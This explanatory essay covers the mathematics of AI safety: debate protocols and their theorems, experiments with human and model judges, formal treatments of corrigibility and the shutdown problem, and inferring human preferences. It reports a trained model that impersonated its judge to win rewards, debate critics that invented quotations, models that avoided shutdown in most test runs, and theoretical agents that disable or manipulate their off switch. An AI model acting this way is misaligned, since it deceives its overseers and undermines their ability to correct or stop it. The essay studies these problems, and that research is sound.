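In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) looked for rules that make the honest debater's work feasible as well as the judge's. They represent human judgement as an *oracle*, O, which takes a question and returns yes or no. A set of instructions, M, describes how to reach an answer by consulting O as often as necessary. In the example, M is "go down the list, ask the director about each claim and add up the reasonable ones". The right answer is whatever M would produce if somebody put every question to O.

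For a yes-or-no question, a good debate procedure has two properties:

- *Completeness*: if the right answer is yes, an honest proposer wins with probability at least c, whatever the critic does.
- *Soundness*: if the right answer is no, a proposer wins with probability at most s against an honest critic, whatever the proposer does.

c must be above 1/2 and s below 1/2. "Whatever" includes strategies that use unlimited computation, while the honest side may use only slightly more computation than M requires.

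When O always gives the same answer to the same question, Brown-Cohen and colleagues achieve c = 1 and s = 0 with simple rules. The proposer writes out the whole calculation, the critic points to one line, and the judge checks that line. The judge can also question a second copy of the proposer that hasn't seen the debate, to stop the proposer from changing its claims. The number of questions to O stays fixed however long the calculation is.

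The opponent matters here because the famous theorems that let a weak checker verify the work of a single powerful prover require the exact code of the calculation, and fail in general when the calculation consults a black box. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) has since developed single-prover methods for calculations that do consult one, so two debaters may not always be necessary.

### When people disagree

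People's answers vary, so the main theorem lets O answer yes with some probability. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the proposer reviews studies on whether caffeine helps students learn and leaves one out, predicting that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in its methods. If the critic objects, the judge puts the question to many people, and the proposer wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to three quarters. In this version c is 3/5 and s is 2/5. These values are enough, because taking the majority result of 101 debates raises a 60% chance of the right result to about 98%.

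The theorem also assumes that small changes in O can't change the result much. If every probability in O moves by at most δ, the probability that M answers yes may move by at most K × δ. Suppose M says yes only if O approves all of 1,000 steps. Lowering each approval rate from 100% to 99.9% lowers the chance of a yes from 100% to 37%, so K is at least 630. If M instead asks O about one randomly chosen step, K is 1.

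The number of human answers grows with K², so the method saves effort only when K is smaller than about the square root of the number of steps. Even when K = 1, the judge would collect about 20 million answers to the disputed question, given the constants in the published procedure. That number doesn't grow with the length of the calculation, and a less cautious analysis would probably reduce it, but no company could pay for 20 million answers.

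There is a Lean proof of this theorem. In outline, the completeness half is:

`∀ O, Lipschitz K M O → ∀ x, Yes M O x → ∀ critic, P(proposer wins) ≥ 3/5`

`Lipschitz` is the assumption about K. The symbol O is a variable, so the theorem covers every possible judge, including one who takes bribes. The theorem therefore doesn't need a definition of good judgement, but its proof is also no evidence that anybody's judgement is good.

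In *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, Irving (2023) told other Lean users that the theorem was "fairly simple" and the paper "just a baby step". He wrote the Lean version mainly to learn the language. It uses shared random numbers, whereas the debaters in the paper generate them jointly. Some constants also differ, and the paper advises readers who are unsure to trust the Lean values.

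### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

In the expenses debate, the critic can find the proposer's mistake by working through the list, but sometimes that is impossible. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that nobody has factored. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but the test doesn't find its factors. Suppose a proposer claims that RSA-2048 is prime, divides the possible factors into ten ranges, and claims for each range that it contains no factor. Both debaters know that one of those ten claims is false, but neither knows which. If the critic picks a range at random, it probably picks one where the claim is true, and the proposer divides that range into ten again.

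This is the *obfuscated-arguments problem*, in which a dishonest debater breaks an easy question into parts so hard that the honest debater can't locate the flaw. It also arose unplanned in earlier debate experiments. The 2023 theorem avoids this problem by requiring the proposer to write out the whole argument, which here would take about 10^308 lines. But the requirement also applies to honest proposers. An AI that submits a large change to a program would have to justify every line in advance, when it might otherwise have needed to defend only one.

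*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) restores the narrowing but turns the critic into an *estimator*, which only estimates how likely each part of the argument is to be true. The other debater, the *prover*, chooses which part to examine next and says whether the estimate for it is too high or too low. The prover gains if it is right about the direction and loses if it is wrong, in proportion to the size of the estimate's error. In the last round, a human judgement replaces the estimate.

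For RSA-2048, if every range is equally likely to contain the factor, the estimator can assign each of the ten claims a 90% chance of being true, since exactly one is false. Suppose the prover picks a range and objects that 90% is too low. It gains 0.1 if the claim is true, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 if the claim is false, so on average it gains nothing. It could do better only if it knew where the factor was, and it doesn't. The estimator therefore only has to be as uncertain as the situation warrants, and can do this without finding the false claim.

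Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that some estimator can do this against any prover, with only moderately more computation than the prover uses. How much more depends on the number of parts, q, because the estimator's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q), which is 512 for three parts and about a billion for ten.

### The price is stability

An honest prover can now lose with a true argument, because the estimator can cast a little doubt on every part. The theorem therefore requires the argument to be *stable*, which means that if each part is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε. Here ρ is a fixed number, and smaller values are better.

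Suppose 400 of 600 studies find that a drug works, and we conclude that most studies support it. Overturning 100 of the 400 would produce a tie. If those 100 were chosen at random, each supporting study would have a 1/4 chance of being overturned, and the conclusion would certainly fail, so ρ is 4. Now suppose an argument has 400 steps that all have to be right. If exactly one step is wrong and nobody knows which, each has a 1/400 chance of being wrong, but the conclusion still certainly fails, so ρ is 400.

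Mathematical proofs are of the second kind. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might prove the mathematical parts of an argument in Lean and use the new protocol for the rest, such as evidence from experiments. This division seems sensible, and it gives a proof-only AI a role in a procedure that also handles questions nobody can formalise.

Only completeness depends on stability. When an argument is unstable, the protocol may reject a true claim, but an honest estimator can still stop a prover from profiting by false ones. Rejecting a true claim is safer than accepting a false one, though a company that wants answers might not tolerate such rejections for long.

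The definition of stability was hard to get right. An earlier preprint defined it slightly differently, which made the main theorem wrong, and three researchers who later joined the paper found and fixed the error. Critch's theorem about FairBot also had an incorrect condition in its statement.

### From a winning strategy to a trained model

Both theorems establish that strategies exist without showing that debaters can learn them. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but nobody knows what it is. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) makes this objection to the PSPACE argument and holds that research on overseeing powerful AI should focus on what debaters can learn.

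The 2025 paper shows that if training reaches a certain equilibrium, the prover answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε. In this equilibrium, the prover commits to a strategy, the estimator responds as well as it can, and neither could do much better. For 95% correct answers with ρ = 4 and a depth of five rounds, both must be within about 0.0000024 of their best possible payoff, on a scale from −1 to 1. Nobody knows how to check whether a large neural network is that close to its best possible payoff.

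Resolution, whose founders include Irving, hopes to use results like this in an *asymptotic guarantee*. Its founders use the term for an assurance that a way of training AI converges to a tolerably low chance of unsafe behaviour if quantities such as training time and the amount of data are large enough. Such guarantees exist for some simple learning algorithms, but the founders say they are not aiming to prove one for neural networks. They want to prove guarantees under certain assumptions about training, then bring real training as close to those assumptions as they can. They acknowledge that debate is useless if its equilibria are safe but practical training can't reach them.

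### Experiments with human and model judges

Researchers have mostly tested much looser debates than the ones in the theorems. In these experiments, two models exchange a few paragraphs, and the judge then decides the whole question instead of a single step. The results are evidence about whether an opponent helps a judge at all, which every version of debate depends on.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar topics in science and technology. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read an exchange in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for one statement each, and chose again. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the people began with a mistaken belief about the topic. They also gave debates to AI judges, which mostly knew the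 facts already:

| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

All of these changes except Claude Sonnet 4's were statistically significant. When a single AI argued for one answer, which was false half the time, people's accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, so the improvement from debate probably came from having an opponent. An earlier experiment on claims about COVID-19, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), found the same pattern, with a gain of 6.9% from debate and a loss of 1.3% from a single adviser. Still, 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

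In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer an explanation for the mixed results with AI judges. They had weaker models judge stronger models' answers to programming and logic problems. Adding a critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings and made no difference in the other two. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims instead of just summarising them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but this one makes sense, given that the judge in the theorems always checks.

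### Training against a judge

None of those debaters had been trained to win. The danger comes from that training, because a model that learns from a judge's verdicts may learn to please the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind on competition-style mathematics, where they could check the answers. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on the verdicts of a weaker model, which stayed fixed during training.

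Without a critic, the model's rewards rose while its answers got worse. It learned to write comments in its solutions that appeared to come from the judge, and by 30% of the way through training it was impersonating the judge or a critic about 90% of the time. With a critic that trained alongside the model, this behaviour had disappeared by the late stages of training. The critic raised peak accuracy only slightly, from 72.6% to 74.7%, while training on the correct answers reached 77.3%. The larger benefit was that accuracy then stayed near its peak. This matters because developers wouldn't know when to stop training if nobody could check the answers.

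The critic learned to fool the judge too. Long critiques won almost every debate, so Kenton and colleagues limited them to 150 words. With a weaker judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution. In a research update on a similar experiment, Wells and colleagues (2026) describe a critic that agreed with the solution at first and then denounced it in the last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions, but the proposer's accuracy kept rising, perhaps because correct solutions were still the most likely to be accepted.

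Kenton and colleagues tested whether training had settled down by playing earlier and later versions of each side against one another. After about 40% of the training, later versions no longer did consistently better, and the two sides didn't seem to be cycling through counters to each other's strategies. This suggests that training can reach something like an equilibrium. But the game has an imperfect judge and a word limit, so the best strategy may include bluffing.

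It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from the contest itself. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026) imitated training by generating many answers and critiques for 28 problems and favouring those that did best with the judge. Adding a critic usually helped, but selecting the strongest critiques made no measurable difference. The experiment was too noisy to rule out a small effect.

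### Errors that don't cancel

The 2023 theorem allows for judges who are inconsistent. If a question splits people three to one, asking more of them gives a better estimate of the split, but it won't correct a mistake that the majority share. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, accepts that the instructions M must handle systematic error as well as noise, and that the debate protocol won't do this.

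The experiments give good evidence that AI judges' errors are systematic, since training repeatedly exposed the same weaknesses. Adding judges helps little if they are alike. Carro and colleagues found that panels of seven copies of one model did no better than panels of three. When the copies discussed a case, those in a correct minority gave up their view more often than those in a mistaken one. Combining people's votes may help a little, since some of their errors may cancel. Across two of the experiments, individuals were right 61.3% of the time after reading a debate, and groups were right 65.3% of the time when the researchers weighted their members' votes by confidence. But the people in that study did not face a debater trained for weeks to exploit them.

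Narrowing makes a systematic error more dangerous, because the debaters choose the question that decides the result. Suppose the finance director misjudges one claim in a thousand, always rejecting valid train fares from one branch office. If an honest proposer gives the true total, the critic can steer the debate to one of those fares. The director then calls it unreasonable, and the proposer loses. A judge who is right about 99.9% of claims can therefore give the wrong verdict in every debate. A proposer trained on these verdicts would learn to leave the fares out.

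Brown-Cohen and colleagues listed this as an open problem in 2023, asking which calculations debate can still verify if O is wrong on a limited set of questions, and whether it matters if those questions are random. Both are mathematical questions that a strong prover could work on once somebody specifies the details. Finding out which questions people get wrong would still take experiments on people.

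## Shutdown: defining an agent that accepts being switched off

If two AI debaters learn to exploit a judge's blind spots, their developers can switch them off and retrain them, provided the systems allow it. But a system with a goal has a reason to resist being switched off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Even a robot that doesn't care about its own survival can work out that the coffee is more likely to arrive if nobody can switch the robot off.

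The system should do its job, let people switch it off or correct it, and not provoke them into doing so. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call such a system *corrigible*. They also want it to be honest with its programmers, to repair safety measures that break (or at least report the damage), and to build only systems that are corrigible too. Researchers now have several formal definitions of corrigibility and theorems about most of them, but they don't agree on which definition is right.

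### A button and two goals

Soares and colleagues, most of whom worked at MIRI, studied the off switch because it is the crudest form of correction. Their agent acts once, sees whether the programmers have pressed a shutdown button, and acts again. It chooses whatever gives the highest expected score according to a utility function, U. The programmers have one function for normal work, U_N, which may contain mistakes, and another that rewards shutting down, U_S. They want to combine the two so that the agent:

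1. shuts down if somebody presses the button
2. has no incentive to stop people from pressing it
3. has no incentive to press it or to get people to press it
4. builds other agents only if they obey the button too
5. otherwise maximises U_N.

The obvious combination uses U_N if nobody presses the button and gives a fixed reward for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose the agent expects 10 points from its work, the programmers have a 50% chance of pressing the button, and disabling the button loses the agent 1 point. If the reward for shutting down is 3 points, the agent averages 6.5 by leaving the button alone and 9 by disabling it, so it disables it. If the reward is 20, the agent does best by getting somebody to press the button, perhaps by doing something alarming. A reward of exactly 10 removes both incentives, but only while the agent still expects 10 points from its work.

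Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had proposed a way to keep the balance. He imagined a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI that turned against people. A clever AI would simply go after the guard or the detonator, unless it was indifferent to the explosion. In the version that Soares and colleagues analysed, an agent that took the first action a gets U_S plus a correction if somebody presses the button:

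`f(a) = E[U_N, if nobody presses] − E[U_S, if somebody presses]`

Here E means the expected value, given that the agent took action a. The correction makes the agent's expected score the same whether or not the button is pressed, so the agent won't give up any score to change the chance of a press. It still shuts down when somebody presses the button, because the correction is fixed by then and only U_S depends on what the agent does next.

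But in both cases the agent now gets the score it would expect if nobody pressed the button, so it plans as though nobody ever will. Suppose it is writing software for construction machinery and could make the machines obey the button by giving up a tiny amount of its score. It won't do so, which violates condition 4.

The agent also has a reason to press the button itself. Suppose the agent gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails. If the agent only watches, it expects 5 points. If it first builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so its expected score "if nobody presses" is 10. The correction then gives it 10 points on tails as well, so the agent builds the arm, violating condition 3. An agent that couldn't reach its button might commit to doing damage after any bad luck, so that people would press the button.

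Soares and colleagues also considered penalizing the agent for actions such as deceiving people or blocking the button. They rejected this because the agent would still have an incentive to look for ways of misleading people that the formal definition of "deception" missed.

### The off-switch game

A different approach is to build a robot that has the same goals as a person but is uncertain what those goals are. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the robot three options: act at once, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or propose the action and let the person decide.

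Suppose the robot estimates that an action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average. A faultless person would allow the action if it was worth +10 and switch the robot off if it was worth −20, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The robot defers because the person's decision gives it information it lacked. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that with a faultless person, deferring is never worse than the other options, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

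Now suppose that the robot is more confident, with a probability of 0.95 that the action is good and 0.05 that it is bad, and that the person makes the wrong choice 25% of the time. Acting at once is worth 9.5 − 1 = 8.5. If the robot defers, the person allows a good action 75% of the time and a bad one 25% of the time, so deferring is worth 0.95 × 0.75 × 10 − 0.05 × 0.25 × 20 = 6.875. The robot therefore acts without deferring. It would defer only to someone who erred less than about 9.5% of the time, while the unsure robot would defer to anyone who erred less than about 43% of the time.

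A robot is sometimes right to bypass the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But the same calculation would also lead a robot to bypass an engineer whom it wrongly considers incompetent.

The theorem therefore assumes that the robot's goal is to give the person what they want, that it has real doubt about its plan, and that the person chooses well. Soares and colleagues had already shown how doubt can fail to help. If the programmers mistakenly define what people want as inner satisfaction, the robot may be unsure whether opiates or stimulants produce more of it, and may study people to find out. But it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging them, because it has no doubt about the definition.

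The robot's incentive to defer also depends on the person knowing enough to judge its actions. If the robot can see that a bridge is sound and the person can't, even a perfectly rational person may refuse to let it cross, so the robot can do better by crossing without asking. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies cases where each side has private information and finds no simple remedy, since giving either side more information can make the robot defer less.

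### Thornley's three theorems

In *The shutdown problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley asks what an agent that doesn't share people's goals will do about its shutdown button. The agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent it from being pressed, or try to cause it to be pressed. Thornley uses "prefers" only to describe how the agent behaves.

By the First Theorem, an agent that prefers carrying on to shutting down will reliably try to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed, and an agent with the opposite preference will reliably try to get it pressed. Most of the theorem's six conditions are modest. For example, the agent must think one step ahead, and it must want a higher chance of getting what it prefers. The condition that looks easiest to drop is that the agent doesn't mind tampering with the button in itself.

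Developers could try to train the agent to be averse to tampering with its shutdown button. Thornley doubts that this would give much assurance, because an agent can tamper in several ways, including making promises, giving misleading arguments, building a decoy button or getting another agent to help. After training against each of these, nobody could tell whether the agent had learned a general aversion or just a list of forbidden methods, or whether the aversion was strong enough to stop it from tampering when it had an unusually good opportunity.

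An agent also escapes the First Theorem if it has no preference about shutdown. The Second Theorem shows that this is rare when the agent's preferences are *complete*, meaning that it can compare any two options:

`∀ X Y, X ≽ Y ∨ Y ≽ X`

Here X ≽ Y means that the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and ∨ means "or". Suppose an agent discovers between 0 and 5 facts before it shuts down, in either a short run or a long one, and prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. If 3 facts in a short run tie with 2 in a long run, then the agent must prefer 3 in a long run to 3 in a short one. Each short run can therefore tie with at most one long run. At most 6 of the 36 pairs of a short and a long run are ties, so in at least 30 pairs the agent has a preference about when it shuts down.

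The Third Theorem is about how much such an agent will give up to prevent shutdown. A useful fact-finder should be patient enough to prefer 101 facts tomorrow to 50 facts today. If people plan to shut it down before tomorrow's work, it will give up today's 50 facts to prevent the shutdown and find 101 tomorrow. A more patient agent will give up more, so patience makes an agent both more useful and harder to switch off.

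Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, disputes what the proofs show about catastrophic risk, not the proofs themselves. The First Theorem describes an agent that nobody has yet asked to shut down, and a request can change what an agent does, as when Thorstad's dog drops something it wants to eat because it was told to. A request is evidence that carrying on could be disastrous, and an agent that respects people's wishes may object to defying a request even if it wouldn't otherwise object to tampering. This is a fair limit on the theorem, but the argument requires the agent to care about the disaster, which is close to what the off-switch game assumes. Thornley wants a safeguard for when training has failed to produce such an agent.

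The experiments that Thorstad reviews are inconclusive. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 AI models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger their shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply. Much of the resistance therefore probably came from confusion about the instructions, but the stakes were low, since shutdown would only have left some maths problems unfinished.

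### An agent that won't pay for a longer run

In an online essay also called *The shutdown problem*, Thornley himself proposes dropping completeness. The agent prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length but has no preference between runs of different lengths. For example, it has no preference between 3 facts in a short run and 2 in a long one, and still has none if the long run offers 5. If it valued the two runs equally, one extra fact in either would make it prefer that run. The agent chooses between runs of different lengths at random.

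With a few further conditions, it follows that the agent never gives up anything to change how long it is likely to run. It acts as if it were certain that it can't affect when it will be shut down. Suppose that allowing shutdown gives a 90% chance of a short run with 1 fact and a 10% chance of a long run with 3. Resisting reverses the odds but loses one fact, giving a 10% chance of a short run with none and a 90% chance of a long run with 2. An ordinary agent resists, because that yields 1.8 facts on average instead of 1.2. Thornley's agent compares runs of the same length, and resisting yields one fact fewer at either length, so it allows shutdown.

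The agent is reckless, as such a person might be. Suppose it can earn its owner $1 today by working or $2 by stealing. If it works, it has a 99% chance of still running tomorrow, when it would earn another $100. If it steals, the chance is 1%. Stealing earns $1 more whether the run is short or long, so the agent steals, even though working would earn about $100 on average and stealing about $3. The developers can at least switch it off and retrain it to object to theft.

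Thorstad describes tests in which Carissa Cullen, Thornley and others trained simple agents to collect coins on a grid without favouring any length of run. The agents learned to do this almost perfectly. But if an agent can collect 1 coin in a short run or 100 in a long one, it still chooses the short run half the time. Thorstad thinks this kind of loss may be too great to accept.

Another objection was that incomplete preferences would make an agent act against its own interests. It might swap a long run with 5 facts for a short run with 3, and then swap that for a long run with 2, which is worse than what it started with. John Wentworth and David Lorell argued that such agents choose strategies that, whatever happens, do worse than some alternative. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* proves that they don't have to. For example, an agent can avoid the bad swaps by making a plan and sticking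 to it.

*What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* raises an objection that is harder to dismiss. An agent might tamper with the button without changing the overall chance of shutdown. Suppose a coin determines how the work goes. On heads, the agent finds no facts in a short run and 10 in a long one. On tails, it finds 5 in a short run and 6 in a long one. People plan to press the button on heads, so a short run yields 0 facts and a long run yields 6. If the agent rewires the button to go off on tails instead, a short run yields 5 and a long run yields 10. The chance of shutdown is still 50%, but the agent finds more facts in runs of either length, so it rewires the button. This is much like the arm that Soares and colleagues described.

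The proposal's defence is that tampering with the stop button nearly always uses up resources, so the agent does worse however long it runs before shutdown. This works if the decision to press the button doesn't depend on how the work is going. But people usually press a stop button because of how the work is going, and an agent could then gain by changing when the button is pressed.

### Nayebi's five rewards

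In Nayebi (2025), *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, the agent has five separate rewards in strict order of importance:

1. asking permission and waiting for the answer
2. keeping the off switch working
3. telling the truth
4. leaving future options open
5. doing the task.

The weights on the rewards are meant to differ so much that the agent never gains by giving up a more important reward for a less important one.

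In the off-switch game, the confident robot gained 8.5 − 6.875 = 1.625 by not asking. If an action is worth either +10 or −20, the robot can never gain more than 10 by acting without asking, or more than 20 by switching itself off without asking. A penalty above 20 for doing either is therefore enough to make it ask, however incompetent it thinks the person is, which is an improvement on the off-switch game. Only Nayebi's proof that the agent does more good than harm needs a vigilant person, meaning one who always stops an action that looks worse than doing nothing.

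The proof is easy because the design already contains most of the conclusion. The agent asks before acting because it gets the most reward that way. It also has to ask before every action, which would make it tiresome to use. The definition of truthfulness applies to each sentence separately, so an agent could satisfy it while mentioning only the benefits of its plan.

Developers would have to train the five rewards into a system, and they would make errors. For a single step, Nayebi proves that the probability of a violation is at most proportional to the size of the errors. The theorem for many steps has much stricter conditions. Let γ be how much the agent values a reward one step later, compared with the same reward now, and let W be the sum of the five weights, with the last multiplied by the largest possible task reward. Each of three safety margins must exceed

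`2W × γ / (1 − γ)`

One of these margins is at most the fourth weight, and the conditions on the weights make W more than 4.5 times the fourth weight. So γ must be below 1/10. The theorem therefore covers only agents that care less than a tenth as much about the next step as about this one, and by Thornley's argument such an impatient agent would be of little use. The limit on the probability of a violation also contains a factor that exceeds a billion after ten steps, so the errors would have to be tiny.

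Nayebi also proves that no program can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever break the rules. An agent could behave well until some other program finishes running and then break them, and no general method can tell whether a program will ever finish. Proofs about particular agents, such as FairBot, are still possible, and Nayebi shows that checking any agent over a limited number of steps is feasible.

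A later paper, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), combines several of these ideas. ("Non-Archimedean" means no amount of one good makes up for the loss of another, much as in Nayebi's ranking.) It attaches a shutdown instruction to each of the robot's possible acts and requires preferences about the acts and preferences about shutdown to be independent of each other. That is a strong assumption, since people usually want to shut a system down because of what it is doing.

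### What the proofs leave to people

Some of the open disputes are mathematical, such as whether a guarantee like Nayebi's can cover a patient agent, and whether any rule for choosing with incomplete preferences keeps an agent useful while preventing it from rewiring the shutdown button. A strong AI prover could help with both after someone defines "useful".

Researchers also disagree about what to require of the agent. Soares et al. and Thornley require that it not bring about its own shutdown. Thorstad drops that condition because he doesn't assume it is bad for an agent to encourage its own shutdown when its actions would lead to a catastrophe. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose an AI whose goal is to be shut down, so that if it escaped human control it would switch itself off instead of doing harm. Such an AI might manipulate people into pressing the shutdown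 button, as Soares et al. warned, but Goldstein and Robinson consider this a less serious problem.

In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) define an agent as solving the shutdown problem if its expected value to people is not negative. By this definition, a benevolent robot that has disabled its own off switch can count as a solution, while an obedient robot with a careless owner may not. Nayebi proved that obedience and benefit are logically independent, but this doesn't settle which definition developers should adopt. Obedience looks like the better target for now, because the main reason to want an off switch is that nobody can reliably tell whether a system is benevolent.

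Bob's account of MIRI's work, that the hard part is knowing which theorem to want, fits shutdown well. Even "shut down" lacks a definition. The model that Soares and colleagues used just labels some of the agent's final actions as shutdown. If somebody presses the button while the agent is running a building site, stopping every crane at once could injure the people below. But making the site safe might take days, and part of the agent would have to keep running until then.

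## Human preferences: what behaviour can and cannot reveal

The robot in the off-switch game tries to give a person what they want, so somebody has to define "what they want" as well as "shut down". Economists have had a formal definition of what a person wants since the 1940s. It suits an ideal chooser, but real people make mistakes, and it is hard to tell their mistakes from their goals.

### The expected-utility theorem

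John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern studied choices between lotteries. A lottery is any list of outcomes with their probabilities, such as a 70% chance of chocolate and a 30% chance of nothing. As Levine sets out the theorem, it has four axioms, with ≽ again meaning "likes at least as much as":

- *Completeness*, which Thornley proposes dropping: the person can compare any two lotteries.
- *Transitivity*: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N, so preferences never go round in a circle.
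- *Continuity*: small changes in probability don't cause abrupt reversals. If L is better than M and M is better than N, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M.
- *Independence*: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change which of the two the person prefers.

If someone's preferences satisfy all four, there is a utility function u, which gives each outcome a number, such that for all lotteries L and M

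`L ≽ M ↔ ∑ ω, L ω * u ω ≥ ∑ ω, M ω * u ω`

Here ω runs over the outcomes, and `L ω` is the probability that L gives ω. This means that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher average utility.

We can work out a person's utilities from their choices. Suppose someone prefers chocolate to fruit and fruit to nothing, and we set the utility of chocolate at 1 and the utility of nothing at 0. If they are indifferent between fruit for certain and a 70% chance of chocolate with a 30% chance of nothing, fruit has a utility of 0.7. The values 0 and 1 are arbitrary, like the fixed points on a temperature scale, so if fruit has a utility of 0.7 for Ann and 0.6 for Ben, it doesn't follow that Ann likes fruit more than Ben does.

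Many people violate the axioms. In a problem that Maurice Allais devised in 1953, option A is £1 million for certain, and option B is a 10% chance of £5 million, an 89% chance of £1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Option C is an 11% chance of £1 million, and option D is a 10% chance of £5 million. Many people choose A over B and D over C. A and B both include an 89% chance of £1 million, and replacing it with an 89% chance of nothing turns A into C and B into D. The independence axiom therefore requires anyone who prefers A to B to prefer C to D, so no utility function fits their choices.

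The theorem doesn't show whether they are making a mistake or the axiom is wrong. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) cites an experiment by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which people disagreed about which answers to the problem were rational. Some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side.

People have practical reasons to satisfy some of the axioms. Someone who prefers chocolate to crisps, crisps to fruit and fruit to chocolate might pay a penny for each swap, and after three swaps would have the original snack and threepence less. But even when a utility function fits someone's choices, it only summarises those choices. It needn't correspond to anything in the person's head, and it doesn't show that the choices are good for them.

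### Three reasons to pick chocolate

Suppose someone always picks chocolate over fruit. At least three explanations fit:

| What the person wants | How they choose | What they pick |
|---|---|---|
| Chocolate | They take what they want most | Chocolate |
| Anything but chocolate | They take what they want least | Chocolate |
| Nothing in particular | They take chocolate out of habit | Chocolate |

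A helpful AI should buy chocolate for the first person, fruit for the second, and either for the third. Watching them for longer won't help it tell them apart, because all three will always make the same choices.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that the problem is completely general. They split a person into a goal and a *planner*, which turns a goal into behaviour and contains all the person's skills, habits and biases. They also assume that the AI already knows what the person would do in every possible situation. Their theorem is that any goal at all fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. In Lean, the statement and its proof take two lines:

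`theorem any_goal_fits (π : Behaviour) (R : Goal) :`
`∃ p : Goal → Behaviour, p R = π := ⟨fun _ => π, rfl⟩`

The proof uses the creature of habit, a planner that ignores the goal and always produces the behaviour π.

Asking people what they want doesn't help, because answering is behaviour too. Someone who hates chocolate but always acts against their own preferences would also say "I love chocolate". Less extreme cases are common. When someone buys a product after seeing a manipulative advertisement, they may now want the product, or the advertisement may have overridden their judgement, and the purchase doesn't show which.

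*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that physical theories are interchangeable in practice if they always make the same predictions. This doesn't hold for accounts of a person's goals that predict the same behaviour, because an AI will act on one of them. Suppose an AI can buy a person chocolate or another snack, and it knows that one is worth a point to them and the other nothing, but not which. Always buying chocolate risks losing the whole point. Tossing a coin loses half a point on average, and no strategy guarantees a smaller average loss.

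### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Suppose the shortest program for everything a person does has a million lines. Any explanation that fits must be about that long or longer, because applying its planner to its goal reproduces the behaviour. But three silly explanations need only a few more lines than the program itself:

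- The person wants nothing and just runs the program.
- The person wants to do exactly what the program does, and always succeeds. By this account, anybody who left their keys at home wanted to.
- The person wants to avoid everything they do, and always fails.

All three are therefore close to the simplest explanation possible. The correct explanation also has a version in which the goal is reversed and the planner reverses it back. This version is only slightly longer, so even if the correct explanation were the simplest of all, simplicity would hardly distinguish a person's goal from its exact opposite.

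The correct explanation is probably much longer than the silly ones, because it has to record which actions are mistakes and how large each mistake is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of those people would have to include both facts. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the correct explanation is longer but don't prove it. They can't state the claim exactly without defining a "reasonable" explanation, and that definition would solve most of the problem.

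### Adding assumptions

People often guess one another's goals, and their guesses often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what others want and what counts as roughly rational, and that they can't have learned these assumptions from behaviour alone. Researchers can give an AI such assumptions, and many have recently studied which ones are enough to infer preferences from behaviour.

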